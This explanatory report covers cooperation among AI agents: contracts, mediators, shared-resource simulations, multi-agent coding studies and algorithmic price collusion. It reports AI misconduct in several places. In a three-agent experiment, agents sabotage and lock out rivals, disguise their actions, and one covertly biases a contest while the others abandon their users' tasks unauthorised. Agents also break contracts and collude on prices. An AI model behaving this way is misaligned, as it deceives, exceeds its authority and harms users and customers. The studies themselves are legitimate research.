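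The agents were conforming rather than cooperating, because no agent gave anything up and agreeing brought no benefit. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Conformity could also keep a group stuck on a bad choice. At β = 3, an agent facing a unanimous group would break away only about once in 400 choices. Because the options were equally good, the experiment can't show whether agents would break away more often if they had evidence that the majority was wrong.

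## Can contracts, mediators and rules make self-interested agents cooperate?

Two similar agents may cooperate because each expects the other to act as it does, but only if they reason in a particular way and judge the similarity correctly. Whoever runs the platform where agents meet can also encourage cooperation by changing the situation they face. A cooperation mechanism is a rule or service that makes it in each party's interest to cooperate, without changing what that party wants. Repetition and reputation are two such mechanisms. Contracts and mediators are two more, and they can work even if the parties never deal with anyone again.

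### A contract and a mediator

In the running example, a lone defector gets 3 and the partner gets 0. Suppose the players first sign a contract under which the defector pays the cooperator 2. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, so cooperation dominates. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because a player gains exactly 1 by defecting in the original game. Both players have a reason to sign, since each can expect 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

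A mediator is a third party that chooses the move of any player who delegates to it. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and will defect for anyone who delegates alone. The table shows A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

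Delegating never earns A less than the alternatives, and it earns more if B delegates too, so both players delegating and getting 2 each is an equilibrium. Both defecting is still an equilibrium as well, because a player facing a defector gets 1 whether they delegate or defect. If the mediator cooperated even for a player who delegated alone, a defector could get 3 against that player, and defecting would dominate again.

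### Four mechanisms and six models

*CoopEval* compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. It first proves that if every player in a one-round game strictly prefers some outcome to one of the game's equilibria, each of the four mechanisms can sustain that outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough δ, the chance of another round. The proof uses a version of permanent retaliation, in which everyone returns to the worse equilibrium once someone deviates.

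Reputation gives the full result, in which punishing a cheat is always worthwhile for the punisher, only if agents can trace how a partner's earlier partners behaved, as in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. Otherwise they could mistake punishment for cheating. If agents see only the partner's own record, the theorem holds in a weaker form that relies on threats an agent might not want to carry out. In every case, everyone defecting and refusing all contracts is also an equilibrium.

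The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points and had the models play one another in four social dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The others were a three-player group project, a pricing game in which each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, and a game in which an investor must trust a business to share its returns.

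The agents wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves. Each agent made a proposal, then all of them voted for the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most votes went forward. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. They could not do this for reputation, where partners change every round.

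| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, also tracing earlier partners | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favours models that cooperate with one another. The result for repetition is the most encouraging, because repetition does not require anyone to enforce a contract or run a mediator. But the calculation only changes how common the six models are, and a developer could train a new model to exploit a mechanism. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes tests against stronger and more deceptive agents as still in progress.

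### Why reputation did worst

Tewolde, who co-led the study, suggests that some mechanisms are easier for models to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. Under reputation, an agent has to read a history, guess what it implies about the partner and decide how to respond. In *CoopEval*, models expressed uncertainty about other players in 58% of their reasoning under reputation, far more than under the other mechanisms. Adding information about earlier partners, which should have helped in theory, lowered the score.

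Oddly, the models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff with the simpler reputation system fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.9, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable.

A different reputation system might have done better, because the ones tested gave agents no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour. The voting stage, by contrast, let agents agree on a contract or a mediator, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Tewolde therefore treats the ranking as a comparison of particular designs and does not conclude that reputation is worse in general. The researchers also ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match-up.

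### Who keeps the gains

An average payoff doesn't show how evenly the payoffs are split. In the group project, everyone gets 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. With contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have got if nobody had contributed. Claude's results varied widely between repeats, but they show that an agent can sign a contract that leaves it worse off.

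Earlier work found that contracts can be both efficient and unfair. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. One agent proposes a contract that moves rewards between agents depending on what they do, and the others accept or refuse. If the agents can observe everything relevant and the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium in which agents make only credible threats has the highest possible total reward. This guarantee is stronger than the theorem in *CoopEval*, which does not rule out bad equilibria.

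However, the proposer can keep all the gains. In the running example, A could propose the contract above and add a signing fee of 1 for B to pay. Both then cooperate, and A ends with 3 and B with 1, the same as B would have had without a contract. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee then fails. An agent may behave wastefully now to get better terms in the next negotiation. Designers can limit the size of payments to make the split fairer, but this may lower the total payoff.

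Payments make some deals possible that no mediator could arrange. In one simulation, an ambulance approaches a junction behind several cars. The ambulance loses 100 points for each moment of delay, and each car loses 1. The cars would lose points by letting it pass, so they have no reason to agree unless the ambulance pays them. In another simulation, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and under a contract the cleaner receives a payment for each piece of waste removed.

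Christoffersen and colleagues found that agents with contracts earned more in total than agents that learned separately or could only give each other gifts. The exception was a harvest with two agents, which had enough apples that they did not have to compete. But the researchers designed the range of contracts by hand for each simulation, and the agents could not break a contract because the software changed their rewards automatically.

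### When agents can break their promises

Most real contracts don't enforce themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks, while prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. Nothing forced the agents to do what they had promised. Depending on the model and setting, agents with a cooperative partner broke the contract in 16% to 90% of runs, even when it was easy to keep.

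Telling agents to keep their word, or describing penalties for breaking it, reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1% but also lowered their earnings considerably. A company that wants its purchasing agent to maximise its earnings therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, unless its partners can tell it has done so or somebody penalises the company.

The agents were not always good at writing contracts either. When conditions were predictable, they agreed on terms that both could meet and benefit from. In one very unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings did so, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. Unless prompted, the agents also failed to specify how to handle foreseeable problems, such as who would pay if a delivery spoiled.

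*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) shows why a promise about the future often needs enforcement. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board on which each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and one who doesn't gets nothing.

Suppose Red can reach the goal alone with 70 points, while Blue needs Red to pay for one move. If Red pays, Red ends with 65 points and Blue with 75. Blue could offer Red 10 points out of its final score, which would leave Red with 75 and Blue with 65. Both would gain, but once Red has paid for the move, Blue has no reason to hand over the points. Red should therefore refuse unless something makes Blue hand them over.

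Wyse and colleagues tried two ways of enforcing such agreements. In one, a judge model turned the agreement into a structured record, both players approved it, and software carried it out. In the other, the judge reread the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. They found that contracts could produce better results than ordinary trading. Software is more predictable, but it can enforce only what it can observe, such as the transfer of a chip or a payment, and not the quality of a caterer's food. A judge can handle vaguer terms, but both sides have to trust it.

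### Rules for a shared lake

A group that shares a resource needs rules that last, and its members may have to write them. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, indefinitely.

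Small excesses add up quickly. If each agent takes 12 tons a month, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third. The agents together then try to take 60 tons and empty the lake.

With the models available in 2024, most groups ruined their shared resource within a month or two. Groups running the best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for a full year in 53% of runs across the lake and two similar settings. The agents in these groups already interacted repeatedly and had a public record of everyone's catches. Piatti and colleagues think the groups failed mainly because the models could not work out the long-term effects of taking too much. An agent that doesn't foresee the collapse has little reason to follow a rule that would prevent it.

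Talking reduced overuse by 21%. But when a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the others persuaded it to take less, but they could not force it to.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the work with three runs per set-up and confirmed that larger models did better. They also found that in groups of different models, stronger ones could lead weaker ones to fish more sustainably.

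Later versions of the simulation added institutions. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents elected a leader who proposed a fishing policy and reported on the catches. This raised the group's welfare score by 55% and made the resource last 129% longer, even though agents could ignore the policy. Voters mostly chose candidates whom the researchers had told to care about the group, so part of the benefit may come from having such candidates available.

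In Rehm's version (*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, 2026), five agents write laws as short programs, vote on them and live under the ones that pass. This resembles Ostrom's principle that users should help to make the rules, except that software enforces these laws automatically. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round. When there was plenty for everyone, 52.5% of runs without laws lasted 12 rounds with no agent starving, compared with 75% of runs with laws. That difference is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons.

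Rehm then let the lake shrink until it could feed only four agents. The table shows how often the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. Agents that the group deliberately removed don't count as starving.

| Arrangement in the shrinking lake | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0 |
| Laws by majority vote | 1 |
| One agent may pass laws alone | 6 |
| Majority vote, with more reasoning before decisions | 11 |
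| Majority vote, with 100 units saved in a treasury | 11 |

The last two arrangements succeeded in different ways. With more reasoning, the agents removed a member in all eleven successful runs, while with a treasury they shared out the savings and kept all five members in ten of the eleven.

Under ordinary voting, the agents often proposed removing someone but almost never agreed to it. Their votes depended heavily on how the ballot presented the choice. Rehm replayed the vote on one law many times. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. Whoever designs the ballot can influence which laws a group of agents adopts.

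The agents in these groups start with equal rights, unlike the members of many real groups. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) simulates a group in which one agent is formally entitled to take everything left in the shared pool.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested what agents do when their instructions conflict and nobody has given them rules for resolving the conflict. Three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

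Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents undid each other's work, locked each other out and disguised what they were doing. Some runs ended when one agent locked the rest out for good, and other runs ended when all but one agent gave up.

Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older, less capable Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or ran out of time without a resolution. But Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed the harmful programs and asked a person to decide.

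In several runs, Mythos 5 agents devised their own procedure, agreeing to test which language made the program run fastest and to let the winner take over. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. It won, and the other two accepted the result and gave up the task their users had set them.

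The contest ended the conflict without a court or any threat of punishment. The agents may have found it easier to agree because they were copies of one model. Since the three instructions were incompatible, at least two users would be disappointed. But the users had no say in whether speed should decide the matter, and the two losing agents accepted a test that a rival had biased in its own favour. Anthropic counts a run as a truce if all the agents agree to a settlement, so a high share of truces doesn't mean that users were satisfied.

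### Who would enforce the rules?

Anthropic notes that agents currently enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Their owners, however, can go to court. Nearly every US state has adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The contract binds the people or companies that use the agents. Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares.

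A victim has to find the owner before suing them. Suppose that in the running example a cheat has to pay 2, but only if the victim can trace it, which happens with probability q. The contract works only if the expected payment, 2q, exceeds the gain of 1 from cheating, so q must be above 50%. If victims can trace one cheat in ten, the payment has to exceed 10, which may be more than the owner has.

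Proposals for agent identity are meant to raise q. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest giving instances of AI systems identifiers that others can look up before dealing with an instance. An identifier could link to information about the system, to whoever is responsible for it, and to a record of past incidents. That record would supply some of what reputation requires. But an identifier alone would not prevent a company from closing down and starting again under another name, or show a partner which of two forked agents owes a debt.

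Liability rules determine who pays and for what. A revised EU law on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI systems. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a restaurant whose supplier's agent broke a catering contract. The restaurant would have to rely on ordinary contract law, which is slow and expensive for small deals. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and be sued, which would add another party that could pay, but no country has adopted their proposal.

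For small deals, a deposit may be more practical. If both players in the running example leave 2 with the platform before they start, the platform can give a lone defector's deposit to the other player, and nobody has to trace anyone or go to court. But the platform has to see who defected, and the deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating. A deposit therefore suits a purchase of computing time better than a partnership in which one side could take over the business.

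Another question is what an agent may agree to on its user's behalf. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose digital credentials that show who authorised an agent and what it may do. With such credentials, the agents in Anthropic's experiment could have seen that none of them had permission to abandon its task and that they needed to ask their users before agreeing to the contest.

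## Do agents that work together do better than agents kept apart?

Contracts and deposits help when each side could gain by cheating. Agents that share a goal have no reason to cheat each other, but they can still do worse by working together. They have to divide the job, share what they find and combine their work, and a mistake in any of these steps can outweigh the benefit of the help. Whether cooperation is worthwhile therefore also depends on how connected agents perform compared with agents working separately, or with one agent doing the whole job.

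### Searching for flaws

Anthropic compared two ways of using agents to find security flaws in open-source software. In one, each agent searched its own section of code alone. In the other, 45 agents received the same general instruction to search 15 projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the connected agents found 266 flaws and the agents working alone found 21.

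These totals exaggerate the advantage of working together. The connected agents used 27 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, while the separate agents used 6.5 million. The separate agents also had to stay in each project's core code, while the connected ones could look anywhere, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside the core code. The connected agents therefore found roughly five core-code flaws per million tokens, and the separate ones found three. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that code, and one run of each isn't enough to establish a difference of this size.

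The two searches had only 12 flaws in common. The separate agents therefore found nine that the connected agents missed, using a quarter as much computing. The connected agents went wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The separate agents covered places that the connected agents might have skipped, so the two searches together found more than either did alone.

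Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that coordination may matter more in a real attack. An agent can often find a flaw in one piece of code without help, but an attacker may need to combine several flaws. If one kind is missing, an agent can ask another to look for it. Many agents acting at once also give defenders less time to respond. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents used methods that others had posted on a message board.

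### Building something together

When agents build a program, one agent's mistake can break the others' work, whereas an agent that misses a flaw does not damage their work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent worked on its own machine and submitted changes to a shared version.

As groups of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents grew, the share of their changes that were merged into the shared version fell steeply. Groups of 80 submitted 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up on them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely because the typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely by itself. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also doing a fair amount of work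 on files that other agents had helped to write.

Giving the agents set roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and a pace that didn't suit human players. The merge rate therefore measures how smoothly the agents combined their work, not how good it was. The experiment also had no game built by one agent for comparison, so it can't show whether the extra agents helped.

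Two other experiments include that comparison. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to add one feature each to the same program, and single agents to add both. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of single agents. The agents in a pair could message each other, and some spent as much as a fifth of their steps doing so. The messages reduced overlapping edits but did not significantly improve the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

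The researchers read 50 of the failures closely. In 42% of them, an agent had been told its partner's plan but acted as if the partner were doing nothing. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26%, the agents failed to exchange information or answer questions.

Adding more agents lowered the success rate on a smaller set of tasks, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of this decline would be expected if each extra agent also added a feature that had to work. If two features both work 69% of the time and their failures are independent, each works about 83% of the time, so three would all work about 57% of the time and four about 47%. The actual success rates were well below these.

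### Agents that don't know about each other

The agents in *CooperBench* at least knew that they had a partner. In large software projects, different people may send agents to change the same code without knowing about each other. One person might ask for a list to be sorted without regard to capital letters, while another asks for an option to sort it backwards. Both agents replace the same line, each with a version that does only what its own user asked for.

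*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) tested pairs of requests like these. In some pairs, the obvious solutions made conflicting changes to the same code. In others, each agent wrote a separate part, and the parts had to fit together. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Parts that must fit together |
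|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and a copy of each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Most of the loss came from agents not knowing what the other person wanted. They could have learned this through messages, but they often read messages too late or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. When agents worked at the same time, in 58% of the failures with clashing requests, each agent's code worked on its own but failed when combined. Six other combinations of model and software showed the same gap between one agent and two working at once.

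Having agents take turns recovered most of the loss and used about as many tokens as having them work at once, but the second agent had to wait for the first. With a hundred agents, the last would wait for 99 others. Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled the share of handovers in which an agent overwrote earlier work, from 15% to 30%. The agents often mistook a predecessor's edits for failed attempts at their own task. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it.

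Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks in which simply combining two good solutions would fail. Their results show how badly agents handle overlapping work, but not how often work overlaps in practice.

### Gains and losses by type of task

For work beyond software, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from three developers. Teams and single agents had the same overall computing budget. The table shows relative changes, so +81% means that success rose from 35% to 63%.

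| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft, a building game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

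Across all tasks and team designs, the average change in performance from using a team was close to zero. Teams did well at financial analysis because the work splits naturally. One agent can read a company's official filings while a second follows the news and a third studies its operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. Making a wall in Minecraft takes only three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. Teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already see, and they used up their budget discussing the task.

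The team whose agents worked without any contact did worst in five of the six rows. But the system joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. Independent judges do better than a single judge only if someone counts their votes, so these results give little evidence of how well agents do when they work separately and their answers are combined with care.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordination took as much work as before. The exact figure is uncertain because the statistical term behind it is no longer clearly significant once they allow for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. A low success rate for a single agent also isn't enough to make a team worthwhile. Single agents did about equally badly at financial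 analysis and command-line tasks, but teams helped much more with financial analysis.

### What gets lost in a message

Teams often appear to do better than single agents because they use more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed that advantage by limiting the number of tokens each system could use for thinking. Their questions required several linked facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39% and the best team design, in which two agents debated, averaged 38%. At every token limit except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning, a single agent was the best option or statistically tied with it.

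They explain this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let C be everything one agent has read, M a message based on C, and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out something important in the original but can't add anything about the answer that wasn't there. Anyone who could answer from the summary could also have answered from the original, by writing the summary first.

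This proof assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it has read. Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered documents, so a team that filters the material first can match or even beat a single agent. The comparison also changes if the team can spend more. A company that needs an answer within the hour may be willing to pay for ten agents if they can split the work.

Some failures come from poor design rather than a basic limit. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular team systems on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Some systems had badly specified roles, lost track of the conversation, or finished without checking their work properly. In other cases, agents ignored what another agent had told them or didn't ask when something was unclear. Most of the systems ran on models that developers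 have since replaced, but later work uses the same categories.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes further failures among agents that serve different users and keep their own information private. For example, an agent may never discover that another has an ability the group needs.

### Facts that only one agent has

A single agent loses its advantage if nobody can give it all the facts. Suppose four people on a hiring committee all know the same two points in favour of Brown, and each also knows one point in favour of Green that the others don't. If every point counts equally, all four would vote for Brown, although together they know four points in favour of Green and only two in favour of Brown.

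Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the facts that show which option is best are divided among a group's members. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for student president. Most groups picked the best candidate when every member had all the facts, but few did when the facts were divided up. Discussion tends to centre on what everyone already knows. People either don't mention facts that only they have or don't press them once the group seems to agree.

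Anthropic gave groups of four agents the same kind of problem, with choices about hiring, investments and property. A majority chose the better option in about 85% of cases when the agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Voting separately wouldn't have helped, because the members start out agreeing on the wrong answer. They need to pool the facts each of them has. A group could ask each agent to list what it knows before anyone states a preference, which would also stop an early majority from discouraging the others. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority gave way.

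### Trusting the right source

An agent that believes whatever a colleague tells it can also go wrong. In another test by Anthropic, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar from the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

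Making agents more sceptical would help here but could make the hidden-profile problem worse. When one agent contradicts three others, a listener that always sides with the three avoids being fooled by a lone liar but also ignores a lone colleague who has the decisive fact. A listener that always believes the one agent learns that fact but is also fooled by the liar. If the two cases are equally common, each rule is right half the time.

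To do better, the listener needs to know something about the particular claim or source. It could ask for evidence that others can check, or look at how often the source has been right in the past. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but still protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so an agent can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

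### Why human teams are different

People gain from working together partly because they become good at different things. Adam Smith estimated in 1776 that ten workers who divided the steps of pin-making could make 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained worker alone might not make 20. He credited practice, the time saved by not switching tasks, and the tools that workers invent for jobs they do all day.

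Copies of one model begin with the same skills, and practice doesn't improve them unless something stores what they learn. They therefore miss part of the gain Smith described from dividing labour, although the agents in the flaw search did build tools and specialise. A person can explain a job to a colleague in much less time than it takes to do it, but Anthropic notes that for agents, passing on the background takes about as much work as acting on it, so delegating saves less.

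Human teams have similar problems when they grow. Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, since the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of n members has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, which is 28 for eight members and 496 for 32. If everyone else reports to one member who coordinates, eight members need seven links and 32 need 31, but the coordinator may become a bottleneck.

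Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested Brooks's idea on groups of up to 32 agents building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total token use kept rising with more agents, so eight agents used more tokens than one to do the same job. The measure also leaves out how good the application was, so it doesn't show that eight is the best team size. A more useful test, which *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) borrows from the study of firms, is whether the benefit of adding one more agent outweighs the extra resources it takes.

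Khatua and colleagues contrast their pairs of agents with human teams, which they say usually become more productive as they add people. But they didn't test human teams on the same tasks, and two programmers who couldn't see each other's work might struggle too.

### Matching the arrangement to the task

The best arrangement depends mainly on whether the parts of a job affect each other and on who has the information.

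| Kind of task | Arrangement that suits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The steps depend closely on each other, and one agent can take in all the information | One agent, or agents taking turns | Two changes to the same few lines of code |
| The parts are separate, but the result has to combine them | Joint work under a coordinator that checks each part | An assessment of a company from its filings, news and operations |
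| Each agent holds facts that the others lack | Joint work in which agents share facts before opinions | A choice between job candidates whom different agents have interviewed |
| There are many places to look, and each find is useful by itself | Independent work pooled at the end, with someone checking the finds and removing duplicates | A search for flaws in 15 programs |
| Several agents can each answer the whole question | Independent work pooled by a vote, provided the agents differ | A diagnosis from the same scan |
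| Nobody needs to combine the results | Independent work | Translating letters for 50 different customers |

The evidence is strongest for the first row, where several research teams compared one agent with many. The evidence for a coordinator comes mostly from one set of financial tasks, and no experiment here tested whether sharing facts before opinions helps agents. A job can also move from one row to another. For example, agents may search for flaws separately, but if two of the repairs affect the same line of code, the agents then need to take turns or give both repairs to one of them.

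Better models could strengthen or weaken the case for teams. As single agents improve, they succeed at more tasks alone and gain less from a team. But Mythos 5 was also much better than earlier models at pooling facts, and Sonnet 5 could share files with fewer conflicts, so newer agents may lose less when they work together.

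## Who gains and who pays when AI systems cooperate?

Agents that work well together can still harm outsiders. The two lamp shops, for example, would harm their customers by agreeing to charge $8 instead of $6. The oldest evidence on machines is about pricing, because sellers were using software to set prices well before modern language models existed.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), had two simple learning programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of estimates, one for every combination of the two previous prices and the price it might charge next. With 15 possible prices, that makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each round, the program moved the estimate it had just used slightly towards

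profit this round + δ × the best estimate for the next round,

where δ is the weight on the future. The programs chose prices mostly at random at first, and later almost always chose the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

After about 850,000 rounds on average, the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0% is the profit from normal competition and 100% is the profit a single owner of all the products would earn, two programs earned about 85%. With three programs the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back. The programs had learned to punish undercutting and then return to cooperation, much as tit for tat with a repair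 mechanism does.

Some economists doubt that pricing programs keep prices high through strategy. Abada and Lambin, in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), argue that the programs can get stuck at high prices because they stop trying other prices too soon. The programs also learn slowly. At one price change an hour, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years, so a firm would have to train its program in a simulation first.

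Evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce when they start using it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for stations whose prices suddenly began to change more often and respond faster to rivals. Adoption raised profit margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise costs drivers about 2 cents more per litre.

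The pattern suggests that competition weakened, because software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption became widespread, which would fit programs that needed time to learn. But the researchers had to infer who used the software, and they could not see how it chose prices.

Speed is one reason why software might keep prices high. Suppose n sellers of the same product charge a high price and share the profit equally. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole profit for one round, after which they match it and nobody earns anything. Keeping the price high pays when

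1/(n(1−δ)) ≥ 1, that is, when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n,

where δ is again the chance of another round. Two sellers need a δ of 1/2 and eight need 7/8. A round lasts as long as rivals take to respond. If there is a 20% chance each week that the market changes and ends the arrangement, sellers who respond weekly have a δ of 0.8, which is too low for eight of them. Sellers who respond daily have a δ of about 0.97, enough for 31. Frequent contact and quick detection of cheats, which help neighbours share a forest, also help sellers overcharge.

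### Language models as sellers

Language models learn much faster than Calvano's programs because their training text already covers price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in a similar market. Each agent saw past prices and profits and could leave notes for itself. Pairs reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Reminding the agents that lowering a price usually increases sales brought prices down, but not to the competitive level. Agents that did not get this reminder expressed more concern in their notes about starting a price war.

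Anthropic ran a pricing game with newer models in 2026. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through the public list of offers.

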